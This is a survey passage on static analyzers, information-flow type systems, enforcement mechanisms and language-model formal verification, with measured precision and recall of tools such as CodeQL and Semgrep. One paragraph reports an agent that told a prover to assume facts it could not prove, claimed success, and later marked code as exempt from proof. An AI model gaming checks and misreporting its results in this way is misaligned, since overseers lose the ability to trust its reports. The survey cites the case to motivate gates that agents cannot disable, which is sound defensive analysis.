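Astrée, an analyzer for C and C++, applies the same principle to harder properties. Patrick Cousot's group at the École Normale Supérieure in Paris built it for safety-critical control software, and Airbus is one of its main industrial users. Astrée lists every division by zero, buffer overflow or similar run-time error that might occur, so an empty list proves that the program has no such errors.

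A sound analyzer can easily overwhelm its users with false alarms, and Astrée limits them by specializing. For example, control software often contains digital filters, which compute each output from recent inputs and their own earlier outputs. An analyzer that tracks only the smallest and largest value of each variable may find no bound on the output and warn of an overflow. Astrée has a technique for filters that can find a bound. Specializing works because control programs resemble each other. A web application that loads hundreds of third-party packages gives an analyzer much less to specialize in.

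### Types for untrusted data

*A Sound Type System for Secure Flow Analysis* (Volpano, Smith and Irvine, 1996) describes a type system that accepts only code whose information flow can be shown safe. Every variable has a security class, such as trusted or untrusted, and data may move from trusted variables to untrusted ones but not back. For secrecy, the classes are "low" and "high", and data may move from low to high but not back.

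The rule for assignments is:

```
x : τ var        e : τ
----------------------
    x := e : τ cmd
```

The conditions above the line must hold for the conclusion below it to follow. Here, the variable `x` and the expression `e` must have the same class, τ. A trusted value, such as a fixed greeting, may count as untrusted, so a program can store it in an untrusted variable. But an untrusted value can't count as trusted, so if `sql` is trusted and `name` is untrusted, `sql := name` has no type and the compiler rejects the program.

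A second rule covers conditions:

```
e : τ      c : τ cmd      d : τ cmd
-----------------------------------
     if e then c else d : τ cmd
```

A command has type τ cmd only if every variable it assigns has class τ or higher. After a test on untrusted data, both branches may therefore assign only untrusted variables. This blocks implicit flows, where a program passes on information without copying it directly. In an example from *Principles of Secure Information Flow Analysis*, a program sets `leak` to 0 if `secret` is even and to 1 if it is odd, which reveals the last bit of `secret`.

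Volpano and colleagues prove that every program with a type has a property called noninterference. For integrity, this means that changing the untrusted inputs cannot change the final value of any trusted variable, provided the program terminates.

That guarantee is stronger than a defense against SQL injection needs. Line 6 of `list_users` tests `names`, which comes from the visitor, so neither branch may assign a trusted variable. The type system would reject even `where = "active = 1"`, which assigns a fixed string. This would be sensible if `names` were a secret. But the visitor is supposed to choose between the two kinds of query, and harm comes only from the visitor's text becoming part of a query. Tracking only explicit flows, as the taint analysis of `list_users` did, is better suited to detecting injection.

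### What static checks, monitors and rewriters can enforce

A type checker accepts or rejects a program before it runs. A system can also monitor a program as it runs and stop it, or rewrite it beforehand so that it cannot do harm. In *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms*, Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider (2006) identify which policies each approach can enforce without interfering with programs that obey them.

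| Mechanism | Policies it can enforce exactly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Static check | Decidable ones | The program stops within 100 steps |
| Run-time monitor | Also some undecidable ones, if it can spot and stop each violation in time | The program never writes to the disk's boot sector |
| Program rewriter | Also some that depend on comparing different runs | The program behaves as if a secret file did not exist |

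A static checker can decide whether a program always stops within 100 steps, because the program can read at most 100 input symbols in that time and the checker can try every possible input. Whether a program eventually stops is undecidable, but a checker can rule out programs that never stop by accepting only those that stop within 100 steps. It then also rejects good programs that take longer. Java's definite assignment rule similarly rejects some programs that would never read an unassigned variable.

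A monitor halts a program when it is about to write to the boot sector, without having to predict the write in advance. Schneider (2000) proved in *Enforceable Security Policies* that a monitor can enforce only safety properties, whose violations occur at a definite point in a single run. "Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property, but information flow is not, because whether `y` reveals `x` depends partly on what `y` would have been in other runs.

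A monitor can also detect a violation too late. Suppose a program releases a shared resource and later uses it again. By the time the monitor detects the second use, another program may already have the resource.

A rewriter can enforce the secret-file policy by removing the file's name from every directory listing the program requests. A program that would have ignored the file behaves as before, and the rewriter doesn't need to determine whether the original would have misbehaved. Similarly, passing query arguments separately means nobody has to decide whether a name was an attack.

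### Queries that cannot come from ordinary strings

Programmers can also change the interface to avoid the need for difficult analysis. *Toward an Agentic Infused Software Ecosystem* (2026) notes that tracking unsanitized input through ordinary strings "requires reasoning over flows across the entire program". Bosque, the programming language it describes, instead lets programmers state in a string's type what the string may contain.

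A library can go further and give database queries their own type, with no way to turn an ordinary string into one. It can also give HTML its own type and escape every ordinary string that a program inserts into a page. The checker then only has to verify that the argument of each call has the right type.

Python's type hints include a type that works this way, `LiteralString`. It covers strings written out in the source code and strings made by joining them. Suppose a project lets its code reach the database only through this function:

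```
def run(sql: LiteralString, args: list[str] | None = None): ...
```

The following code uses the repaired `quote` and is safe on a database that follows standard SQL escaping:

```
 1  def quote(text: str) -> str:
 2      return "'" + text.replace("'", "''") + "'"
 3
 4  def find_users(names: list[str]):
 5      where = "name = ''"
 6      for n in names:
 7          where = where + " OR name = " + quote(n)
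 8      return run("SELECT * FROM users WHERE " + where)
```

The type checker refuses line 8. `quote` returns an ordinary `str`, and joining a `str` to anything gives another `str`. The checker has no way to know that this particular `str` is harmless. But the program is easy to rewrite:

```
 1  def find_users(names: list[str]):
 2      where = "name = ''"
 3      for n in names:
 4          where = where + " OR name = %s"
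 5      return run("SELECT * FROM users WHERE " + where, names)
```

Every piece of the query is now a string from the source code, so the checker accepts it. The query finds the same users as before.

This gate also avoids some of what CodeQL misses by default. `LiteralString` excludes text from the program's own database and from packages that CodeQL has no model for, since neither is a string from the source code. However, a package without type hints may return values of type `Any`, which Python's type checkers accept anywhere, so a strict gate has to reject those values too.

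The type check also depends on `run` being correct. A query with quotation marks around `%s` is still a `LiteralString`, but it can be open to injection, as GitHub's example shows. `run` would have to detect that mistake. But `run` is one short function, and reviewing it carefully is much easier than tracing every string in the program.

### When a model writes the code

A strict gate becomes more attractive if a language model writes the code. In the earlier collection of 1,000 programs, the analyzer rejected 196 harmless ones. At 15 minutes each, a developer would need 49 hours to deal with them. A model can rewrite them using some tokens, as long as it can find a version that passes.

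Some experiments have tested this with types. *TypePilot* (Sternfeld, Kucharavy and Dolamic, 2025) had three open models write Scala code for five tasks prone to HTML, shell or URL injection. Only 1 of the 15 programs resisted injection, as judged by manual assessment. When the models were prompted to use Scala's type system for safety, 6 programs did. When a model first listed the vulnerabilities and then rewrote the code using types, 14 did, although one of those failed the check for correctness and compilation. The test was tiny, and it can't separate the effect of the types from that of the vulnerability list.

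*Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses the compiler to decide which code can run. Its Scala library wraps secret data in a type called `Classified`, and a program can process the contents only with functions that have no side effects. A function that writes the secret to a file has the wrong type, so the code doesn't compile. Models wrote code under these rules with no significant loss in task performance.

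Another approach applies the type rules while the model is writing. In *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2025) check each token before adding it to the program and reject it if no continuation could have correct types. If a model has written `parseInt(num` and `num` is a number, the model cannot close the bracket yet, because `parseInt` needs a string, but it can continue with `.toString()`.

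On two benchmarks, this cut compilation errors by 75% and 52%. Generation took 39% and 52% longer, and some programs still failed because the model got stuck in a loop and never finished. *Learning to Guarantee Type Correctness in Code Generation through Type-Guided Program Synthesis* (2025) reaches a similar guarantee by having the model build a proof of type correctness along with the program. With a type like `LiteralString` in the interface, the same technique could stop a model from writing the injection, although neither method targets security.

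Formal verification can establish much more than types can, and it requires more from the model. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan and Kan, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 wrote proofs for the proof assistant Coq. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) used Dafny, a language whose compiler tries to prove that each program meets its stated conditions. The system returned the verifier's errors to the model and allowed 20 attempts. *Verified but Vacuous* (Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues, 2026) reports results for a pipeline that also writes the specification.

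| Given to the model | What the model writes | Test | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statement to prove | Proof | 318 lemmas from one Coq library | 100% |
| Program and specification | Hints for the verifier | 782 Dafny programs | 92.7% |
| Problem and specification | Program and hints | 250 competition problems in Dafny | 56.4% |
| Problem only | Specification, program and hints | 687 coding problems in Rust | 7.8% |

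The tests differ in difficulty, so the table is only a rough comparison, but the decline fits the finding of *SWE-Proof* (2026), a benchmark of real software repairs, that writing the specification is the key unsolved part. Retrying clearly helps, since GPT-5.5 succeeded only 11.6% of the time on the competition problems with a single attempt. The language matters too. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) cites a benchmark on which at least one of several models solved 82% of the Dafny tasks, but only 44% of those in Rust and 27% of those in Lean.

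The largest practical example is in Philipp (2026), *The Prover Is the Judge*. Agents wrote nearly all of a 77,700-line collection of security software in SPARK, a verifiable subset of the language Ada, and the prover proved all 49,280 proof obligations. One encryption module took about six hours of human supervision, while a junior developer had needed about six weeks for a comparable one. Based on this comparison alone, Philipp estimates that supervision costs fell by a factor of 20 to 40.

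Repeated attempts are safe only if the model can't disable the gate. Early in Philipp's project, an agent that couldn't prove some facts told the prover to assume them and reported success. After Philipp banned this, the agent marked sections of code as exempt from proof. Breen and colleagues reject any program that contains such assumptions or changes the original specification. For the same reason, Odersky and colleagues ban unchecked type casts and reflection. A `LiteralString` gate would need to ban comments that tell a Python type checker to ignore a line.

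### Objections to strict gates

**Some useful programs have no version that the check would accept.** A tool that lets analysts type their own SQL cannot use `run`, so the project needs an exception and someone to review it. Other programs can be accepted but perform worse. Breen and colleagues ran their verified solutions to competition problems under the original time and memory limits. Only 32 of 75 solutions to the easy problems passed, and 6 of 52 to the medium ones. None of the failures was a wrong answer. Part of the slowdown came from translating Dafny into Python, but the specifications also had no speed requirements, so the models could choose slow methods that were easy to verify.

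**A proof covers only the code that was checked.** *SWE-Proof* keeps its proofs manageable by modeling only new or changed code and using axioms to describe the functions that code calls. If an axiom is wrong, the proof may be worthless. Philipp's collection relies on an unverified compiler and on unverified code for network sockets and random numbers. An analyzer's library models are similar assumptions, although a strict gate can at least reject calls to functions that have no model.

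Someone has to state the policy that a verifier checks. Vempaty and colleagues reran an existing Dafny pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7, and the verifier accepted 99.1% of the model's attempts. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no stated condition on their results, so the verifier had little to prove beyond basics such as termination. Only 1.9% referred to a separate specification. Even in the researchers' own pipeline, which requires such a reference, 11% to 15% of verified programs failed hidden tests.

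I think this objection is weaker for security than for correctness in general. A full specification has to describe what a program should do, so each program needs its own. A security rule such as "only strings from the source code may become SQL" is one sentence, and a security team can write it once for every program in the company.

**A gate doesn't catch flaws outside its policy.** One of Philipp's agents swapped two fields in the formula for an SSH session key. Every proof still passed because no one had specified the formula, and the mistake surfaced only when the program failed to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH. Proofs of functional correctness also don't cover timing, which can reveal a secret key. The rewritten `find_users` is free of SQL injection but doesn't check whether the visitor is allowed to see the users.

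## Measured accuracy on human-written code

Most software goes through ordinary analyzers, which come with no guarantee, so their error rates have to be measured. This is hard because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a large program. *Many Tools, Few Exploitable Vulnerabilities* (2026), a survey of 246 security analyzers, found that researchers had evaluated nearly all of them on custom benchmarks. Only 11.8% of the analyzers had reportedly found even one exploitable vulnerability.

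Researchers usually test analyzers against CVEs (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the numbered entries in a public catalog of known flaws. They run an analyzer on a version of the program that still has the flaw, then check whether any alert points to the code that the fix changed. This measures recall fairly well. Precision is harder to measure, because an alert elsewhere in the program could be a false alarm or could point to a flaw that nobody has reported yet.

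### What counts as a correct alert

In *QLCoder*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) ran CodeQL's standard security queries on CWE-Bench-Java, a public collection of Java projects with known CVEs. On 130 of these CVEs, CodeQL had a recall of 20% and an average precision of 5.5%.

Both figures depend on where the fix was. For each CVE, Wang and colleagues take the source-to-sink paths that CodeQL reports in the vulnerable version:

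- recall is 1 if at least one path passes through code that the fix changed, and 0 otherwise
- precision is the share of paths that pass through such code

The results are then averaged over the CVEs. A real flaw elsewhere in the project counts as a false alarm, even if an attacker could exploit it, while a path that crosses the changed code for an unrelated reason counts as correct.

Averaging precision across CVEs lowers the figure further. CodeQL's precision is zero for any CVE whose listed flaw it misses, however many paths it reports, and it missed the flaw in 80% of the CVEs. If projects with no alerts also count as zero, the average precision for the other 20% must be 0.055 / 0.20, or about 28%. So the 0.055 doesn't mean that a developer who opens a random CodeQL alert has a 5.5% chance of finding a flaw.

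Precision looks better when people judge each alert individually than when alerts are checked against a benchmark's list of flaws. In *Memoir* (2026), Guan, Hou and colleagues used the CWE-Bench-Java list to label 865 CodeQL alerts on that benchmark, and about 96% were false. They also report that security engineers at Tencent, a Chinese internet company, reviewed alerts on production software themselves and found a precision of 42% for CodeQL and 65% for another analyzer, XCheck. For *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026), researchers inspected warnings from real Java projects and found that an average of 77% of CodeQL's warnings were false, compared with 86% for SpotBugs and 93% for Semgrep.

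CodeQL's measured precision thus ranges from about 4% to 42%. Differences in labeling probably don't explain the whole gap, because the code tested also differs and the Tencent figure comes from only about 50 alerts. But a precision of a few percent, measured against a list of CVEs, is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate of the tool's true precision.

### Recall on known vulnerabilities

The recall figures are more reliable because unlisted flaws don't affect them. They could still be too low if analyzers flag the line where the damage happens but the fix is somewhere else. Lipp, Banescu and Pretschner (2022), in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Static C Code Analyzers*, checked 111 flaws and found the cause and the damage in the same function for 92% of them.

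Their study ran six analyzers on 27 C and C++ programs with 1.15 million lines of code and 192 known vulnerabilities. They counted detections in four ways:

| What the analyzer had to flag | Missed by the best single tool | Missed by the best combination |
|---|---|---|
| At least one affected function | 47% | 30% |
| At least one affected function, with the right class of flaw | 70% | 57% |
| Every affected function | 64% | 43% |
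| Every affected function, with the right class of flaw | 80% | 69% |

The best single tool was a commercial product that the paper doesn't name. CodeQL did worse, partly because it produced no results for the 19 programs of the Binutils suite after running for more than two weeks. Its score counts all 59 flaws in that suite as missed.

A year later, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison and Evaluation on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Java*, tested seven free tools on 165 Java programs, each with one CVE. The counting rule affected the results even more here. Semgrep raised an alert in the right file for 60 of the 165 flaws, but flagged the right method and named the right type of flaw for only 9. With the same change in rule, CodeQL's count fell from 24 to 11, a recall of 6.7%. All seven tools together found 48 flaws, or 29%.

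It is hard to tell whether CodeQL has improved since then. Wang and colleagues' 20% figure comes from a 2025 version tested on a different set of CVEs. In a 2026 study, described below, CodeQL's ten noisiest Java queries found 7 (8.6%) of the 81 known flaws they should cover. Of those 81 flaws, 76 were of two types, so the result is little evidence of how CodeQL's other queries perform.

Known CVEs may also be harder to detect than the average flaw. If a project already runs an analyzer, its developers can fix what the tool catches before release, and those flaws never get a CVE. The catalog then contains a disproportionate share of flaws that analyzers miss. New code that nobody has scanned still has whatever flaws an analyzer would catch, so recall on it could be higher. None of these studies measures the size of this effect.

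### Why synthetic test suites give different figures

Synthetic suites avoid the problem of unlisted flaws because their authors plant the flaws and know where they are. The best known are Juliet, which has small test programs in C, C++ and Java, and the OWASP Benchmark for Java. Lipp and colleagues write that many evaluations on such suites report detection rates of around 80%, but they doubt that these rates apply to real programs.

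Li and colleagues ran the same seven tools on the OWASP Benchmark and on their 165 real programs. The second column of the table gives each tool's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The last column counts the flaws a tool still reported in the fixed version of the program.

| Tool | F1 on the OWASP Benchmark | Real flaws found, of 165 | Still reported after the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
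| Contrast | 84.4% | 1 | 1 |
| SpotBugs with FindSecurityBugs | 82.8% | 17 | 16 |
| Semgrep | 79.8% | 9 | 4 |
| CodeQL | 49.0% | 11 | 5 |
| Horusec | 29.7% | 21 | 6 |
| SonarQube | 27.0% | 9 | 5 |
| Insider | 13.9% | 4 | 4 |

The tool that performed best on the synthetic suite performed worst on real programs. Horusec, which performed best on real programs, matches code against regular expressions.

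One reason for the difference is the base rate. The OWASP Benchmark has 1,415 vulnerable test cases and 1,325 safe ones, so 52% are vulnerable. A tool that flagged every case would have 100% recall and 52% precision, giving an F1 of 68%, which is higher than the scores of four of the seven tools, including CodeQL. In the C programs Lipp and colleagues studied, the known flaws affect only 223 of 55,203 functions, or 0.4%, so flagging every function would be useless.

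The other reason is the code itself. Both of Li and colleagues' collections include path traversal, a flaw that lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. In one OWASP test case, the program reads a cookie, decodes it, appends it to a folder name and opens the file, all within a few lines. In the real flaw CVE-2018-9159, one method partly cleans up a path and stores it in a field of an object. Another method later reads the field and opens whatever file it names. To report this flaw, an analyzer has to follow the data through the object from one method to the other and recognize that the cleaning is inadequate. CodeQL and SpotBugs detected the synthetic path traversal cases but only 16.7% of the real ones.

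Synthetic suites are sometimes representative of real code. *A Comprehensive Study on Static Application Security Testing (SAST) Tools for Android* (2024) found no significant difference between tools' performance on synthetic and real benchmarks. Most flaws in both benchmarks were particular ways of calling sensitive functions. A tool can recognize those without following data very far, so the complexity of the surrounding program matters less.

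### What 500 false alarms had in common

Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, studied why CodeQL raises false alerts. They ran CodeQL's extended set of 124 Java security queries on 167 vulnerable versions of 110 projects in CWE-Bench-Java. They then picked the ten queries with the most alerts that didn't match a listed CVE. These raised 19,456 such alerts, which contained 52,024 separate paths and code locations.

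Log injection, where a visitor's text reaches a log file and may forge entries in it, accounted for 11,613 of the alerts. Another 2,987 warned of sensitive data in logs, and 1,195 of user input in file paths. The other seven queries looked for:

- arithmetic on user input
- cross-site scripting
- security checks that a user can influence
- comparisons between numbers of different sizes
- locks that the program may not release
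- SQL built by joining strings
- requests without protection against forgery from another site

The researchers drew 50 paths or locations at random from each query's results and read the surrounding code, often the whole project. They excluded any that looked like a real flaw, which left 500 confirmed false alarms. Because the sample contains only false alarms, it can be used to study their causes but not to estimate how common they are.

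| Main reason the alert was wrong | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL missed a check or constraint that made the code safe | 183 (36.6%) | Apache Jena deletes a folder named in a request, but only after finding the name in its list of datasets |
| The code was outside the production attack surface | 147 (29.4%) | An offline evaluation tool in Apache Tika builds SQL from files that its operator supplies |
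| CodeQL was wrong about who controls the data or can see the output | 138 (27.6%) | Apache Kylin copies a file to a path taken from a request, but only administrators can send that request |
| CodeQL overlooked the code that releases a lock | 25 (5.0%) | Apache RocketMQ releases the lock in a `finally` block, which runs even after an error |
| The sink was harmless | 7 (1.4%) | Apache NiFi writes data to an internal stream, not to a web page |

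The reasons for false alarms differ a lot between queries. In 48 of the 50 alerts about security checks that a user can influence, the request affected which branch the program took, but the branch had nothing to do with bypassing a security decision. For SQL built by joining strings, half of the false alarms were in tests, examples and other non-production code.

These percentages apply to the sample, not to all of CodeQL's alerts. Log injection accounted for 60% of the alerts but only 10% of the sample. Its most common cause, in 22 of its 50 cases, was that only a privileged user could trigger the flow. Weighting the sample by the number of alerts would therefore probably increase the share of cases attributed to misjudged control of the data, the third row of the table.

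Some labels also depend on whom a project trusts. In the Kylin example, CodeQL correctly reported that text from a request influences a file path. Sajadi and colleagues call the alert false because the project trusts administrators, but a company that worries about stolen administrator accounts might want to see it.

### Combining tools and tightening rules

One response to low recall is to run several analyzers and accept an alert from any of them. In Lipp and colleagues' most generous count, the best combination of five tools found 34 more flaws than the best single tool. It also flagged about 8,300 more functions, or 15% of all the functions in the programs. That is one more known flaw per 240 or so additional functions, compared with about one per 290 functions in the programs as a whole. The extra alerts are more useful than this comparison suggests, because the best single tool had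 already found more than half of the flaws, leaving fewer in the remaining code. Reviewing the extra alerts would still be slow.

The Java results are less favorable to combining tools. Horusec alone found 21 flaws but still reported 6 of them after the fix. Adding CodeQL, SpotBugs and Semgrep raised the number found to 45, but the tools still reported 30 of those after the fix. An alert that remains after a successful fix probably never depended on the flaw. Excluding those detections leaves 15 for Horusec alone and 15 for the four tools together. The combination points reviewers to more of the vulnerable methods, but it was no better than Horusec alone as an automatic test of whether code is vulnerable or fixed.

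Tightening the rules can reduce false alarms but risks missing real vulnerabilities. Sajadi and colleagues changed ten queries to suppress the patterns of false alarms they had found. One change ignores files in test and example folders, and another ignores a lock if a `finally` block releases it. Together, the changes removed 409 of the 500 reviewed false alarms, or 81.8%.

They had much less effect on the full output of the ten queries, removing 15.8% of about 20,000 reports. They also removed 7 of the 56 reported paths that matched a known flaw, or 12.5%. True and false reports disappeared at nearly the same rate, so precision hardly changed. The 12.5% is rough because the 56 paths belong to only seven CVEs and 53 of them came from one query. The paper counts the loss in paths, so CodeQL may still have reported all seven vulnerabilities through other paths.

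Switching off the two logging queries would have been a cruder change, but it would have removed far more unmatched alerts. Those queries raised 75% of them and detected none of the seven vulnerabilities, so measured recall would not have fallen. But the benchmark has no log injection CVEs and only three that involve sensitive data in logs, so it can't show what a project would lose by switching them off.

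### Three causes of error

The errors in these studies have three main causes. The first is approximation, where the analyzer reads the relevant code but simplifies it too much, for example by assuming that every branch can run. The second is a missing or badly written rule or library model. The third is a lack of information about the application's context, such as whether a file ever runs in production or who is allowed to send a request.

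Context is the largest cause of false alarms in the sample. Of the 500 cases, 285 (57%) involve code outside the attack surface or mistakes about who controls or sees the data. Even an exact data-flow analysis would raise most of these alerts, because the data does flow from the source to the sink.

Sajadi and colleagues also give the most common cause for each query, which allows a rough split of the other 215 cases:

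- Around 140 are problems with rules or models. They include 84 alerts where a request merely influenced a branch, 49 where CodeQL didn't recognize a validation step, and the 7 harmless sinks.
- At least 60 are approximation errors. In 35 of them, limits on the possible values made the reported problem impossible, and the other 25 are the lock alerts.
- The remaining 15 or so could belong to either group.

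The boundary is unclear, since a validation step like the one in Jena is also a fact about the application. But approximation, the only one of the three causes that the undecidability theorems apply to, accounts for perhaps one false alarm in eight.

Weak rules are the main cause of missed flaws. Li and colleagues reviewed the 117 CVEs that all seven Java tools missed. They judged about 15% of them hard for any static analyzer, such as flaws that let an attacker exhaust a server's memory. For 3 of the 117, no tool had a rule. In most of the other cases, the tools had rules for that type of flaw, but the rules were too weak. For example, the tools missed 52 of 57 flaws in which a program rebuilds objects from untrusted data. Some tools had short lists of sources and sinks, and some couldn't follow the data through complicated code.

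Missing rules and models appear to cause most of the misses, though approximation still causes some. Wang and colleagues found that CodeQL's recall on the 130 CVEs rose from 20% to 80% when a language model wrote a separate query for each flaw. The engine was the same, so about three-quarters of the misses seem to come from the standard queries rather than the engine. In 64 of 70 cases where CodeQL lost a real flow in JavaScript code, *Preserve the Vulnerability, Break the Alert* (Cao, Ding and Xu, 2026) traced the loss to gaps in CodeQL's models of library functions that it already partly covers.

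The cause of a false alarm also affects whether one repair can help many projects. A `finally` block works the same way in every Java program. Sajadi and colleagues' change for locks removed 20 of the 25 reviewed false alarms of that kind, and 49% of all reports from the lock query. Their change for privileged users removed 111 of 126 reviewed false alarms, but only 2.7% of all reports from the eight queries it applied to. It identifies privileged code by name, such as the method `validateSignature` in the class `OAuthProviderProcessingFilter`, but other projects use different names.

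## Measured accuracy on code written by language models

A language model often writes a single function with no web handler around it, so an analyzer that tracks data from incoming requests can miss flaws because it finds no request data to track. Recall might otherwise be higher than on known CVEs, because nobody has scanned the generated code yet and the programs that researchers request are usually short.

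Four studies from 2026 compare alerts with a separate verdict, which comes from human reviewers, exploits, security tests or a language model.

### Hand-labeled programs

In *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2026) had reviewers label 1,080 Python programs by hand. GPT-4o wrote ten programs for each of 108 tasks and revised each program after criticizing its own first attempt. Each task tends to bring out one type of flaw, such as SQL injection, and the reviewers looked only for that type. They found it in 39% of the programs. A second reviewer labeled one program from each task, and the two reviewers almost always agreed.

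The study tested CodeQL, a data-flow analyzer, and Semgrep, which has both pattern rules and taint rules:

| Flagged by | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 34% | 67% |
| Semgrep | 54% | 52% |
| Both | 30% | 76% |

A clean CodeQL scan lowers the chance that a program is vulnerable only from 39% to about 32%. About 421 of the 1,080 programs are vulnerable. CodeQL flags 143 of those, plus 71 safe ones. Of the 866 programs it doesn't flag, 278 are vulnerable.

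After a clean Semgrep scan, the chance that a program is vulnerable falls to about 30%, but Semgrep also flags 210 safe programs. Accepting only programs that pass both Semgrep and CodeQL doesn't help much, because CodeQL finds few flaws that Semgrep misses. About 30% of the programs that pass both are still vulnerable.

CodeQL's recall of 34% is well above the 7% to 20% measured on known flaws in Java projects, although the programming language and the counting rules also differ.

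The figures are less exact than a sample of 1,080 programs would suggest, because ten answers to the same task tend to resemble each other. The labels also don't cover other types of flaw, so if the researchers counted alerts about those flaws as wrong, the true precision is higher. The researchers report that 61% of CodeQL's verdicts match the reviewers', but the recall and precision imply about 68%.

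One of the flaws that both analyzers missed came from a small mistake in a program that redirects visitors to another page. The program uses a regular expression to restrict the destination to one approved domain, but browsers treat anything before an @ sign in a web address as a user name. An attacker can write the approved domain, an @ sign and then a malicious domain to send visitors to the malicious one.

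### Exploits against working programs

A successful exploit is stronger evidence of a vulnerability than a reviewer's judgment. *A.S.E 2.0* (Yu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses 145 tasks built from real CVEs in 51 projects. For each task, the researchers took the last vulnerable version of the project and removed the code that the security fix later changed. A model had to rewrite the missing code from a description that didn't mention any attack or defense. The researchers then built the project, ran functional tests and attacked it with an exploit for the original flaw. They had already checked that each exploit worked on the vulnerable version and failed on the fixed one.

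Six models wrote 49,590 programs in the main experiment, and 28,984 passed the functional tests. Yu and colleagues ran CodeQL and Joern, both data-flow analyzers, on the working programs:

| | Exploit failed | Exploit worked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alert | 5,138 | 8,778 | 13,916 |
| Alert | 1,901 | 13,167 | 15,068 |
| Total | 7,039 | 21,945 | 28,984 |

Of the 15,068 programs with an alert, 13,167 were exploitable, a precision of 87%. There were 21,945 exploitable programs in total, so recall was 60%. Of the 13,916 programs with no alert, 8,778 were exploitable, or 63%. The share among all working programs was 76%, so a program with no alert was only slightly less likely to be exploitable than average.

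Most of the difference between the 87% precision in this experiment and CodeQL's 67% on the GPT-4o programs comes from the base rate. The analyzers flagged 27% of the programs that resisted the exploit, so an alert multiplied the odds of a flaw by 60/27, or about 2.2, compared with about 3.2 for CodeQL's alerts on the GPT-4o programs. If 39% of the programs in this experiment were vulnerable, the alerts would have a precision of 59%.

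The experiment also made the analyzers' job easier than usual. Each task had queries for its own type of flaw, and only alerts whose path crossed the rewritten code counted. In ordinary use, nobody knows which flaw to look for. Every task comes from a place where human developers had already made a security mistake, so the 63% would be far too high for a typical function.

Yu and colleagues also ran the same queries on the original human-written code, where they missed 17% of the vulnerable versions and flagged 13% of the fixed ones. Both error rates were roughly twice as high on the model-written replacements, where the queries missed 40% of the exploitable programs and flagged 27% of the others.

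The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers used the known versions to calibrate the queries, so the queries may fit those versions unusually well. The second set of figures also gives more weight to tasks that models solved often. But at least part of the drop has a plausible cause. Models often write code that nearly defends against the attack, such as a bounds check that is off by one, and a query can misclassify it as a real defense.

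Some of the 1,901 apparent false alarms may be real flaws that the exploit didn't trigger. On 40 of the tasks, the researchers tried three variants of each exploit, and these broke 7.3% of the programs that had resisted the original. If the same share held for all tasks and every one of those programs had raised an alert, the false-alarm rate would still be about 21%.

### The same tools on three benchmarks

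In the third study, recall depends almost entirely on the benchmark. In *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026) mainly study how models respond to alerts, but they first check how well the alerts identify insecure code. They ran Bandit (a pattern matcher) and Semgrep (with its security-audit rules) on programs from three models. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, which wrote the most working programs. The last column is calculated from the others.

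| Benchmark | Source of the verdict | Working programs | Recall | Insecure overall | Insecure if flagged | Insecure if not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecEvalPlus | Security tests | 347 | 4.2% | 62.0% | 75.0% | 61.5% |
| BaxBench | Exploits | 166 | 32.4% | 41.0% | 38.6% | 42.2% |
| RiskyPy | Language-model judge | 211 | 93.8% | 45.5% | 47.6% | 27.3% |

Recall ranges from 4% to 94% across the benchmarks, with the same model and the same two tools. The researchers chose the benchmarks to produce such a spread, so neither figure is a good estimate for ordinary code.

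Many of the security flaws in SecEvalPlus have no recognizable code pattern. The analyzers flagged only 12 of the 347 working programs, including 9 of the 215 insecure ones.

RiskyPy, by contrast, includes only tasks for which Bandit or Semgrep had flagged a model's solution, so high recall is almost guaranteed. But the analyzers flagged 189 of the 211 programs, including 99 of the 115 that the judge considered secure. Only 22 programs had no alert, and 6 of those were insecure. RiskyPy is still the only one of the three benchmarks where a clean scan was much evidence that a program was secure.

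On BaxBench, which consists of small web applications, the alerts did not help identify which of this model's applications were exploitable. Flagged applications were slightly less likely to be exploitable than the others. The most common alert warned that the server accepted connections on every network address. The task requires this so that the tests can reach the server, which means the alert does not indicate whether an application is secure.

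Results were similar for the other two models. On SecEvalPlus, the analysis had recall between 5% and 6% for both Qwen models, and the programs it flagged were no more likely to be insecure than the models' programs in general. It did slightly better on Qwen2.5-72B's BaxBench applications, where 68% of those flagged were exploitable, compared with 61% overall.

The RiskyPy labels are also unreliable. Two software engineers labeled 50 RiskyPy programs and agreed on only 33. The language-model judge agreed with each of them about three-quarters of the time. Random mistakes in the labels make flagged and unflagged programs look more alike than they are, so the alerts may be more informative than they appear in the table. Such mistakes don't explain the results on the other two benchmarks, where tests and exploits determined the labels.

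### Exploits for files with no alerts

In *Beyond Static Guarantees*, Pourleyli, Urmi and Melo (2026) ran Bandit and Semgrep, with Semgrep's automatic choice of rules, on 1,355 Python files and discarded the 701 with alerts. GPT-5.4-nano read the 654 files that passed and suggested 394 possible flaws in 235 of them. An agent using the same model wrote exploits for those flaws and ran them in isolated containers. It tested each flaw in five separate runs, and a flaw counted as confirmed if at least three succeeded.

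The agent confirmed 120 flaws in 83 files, or 12.7% of the files that had passed. Nobody tried to exploit the 701 flagged files, so the analyzers' precision and recall can't be calculated from this study. The 419 files without a suggested flaw also went untested, so if the confirmations are right, at least 12.7% of the passing files in this collection are flawed.

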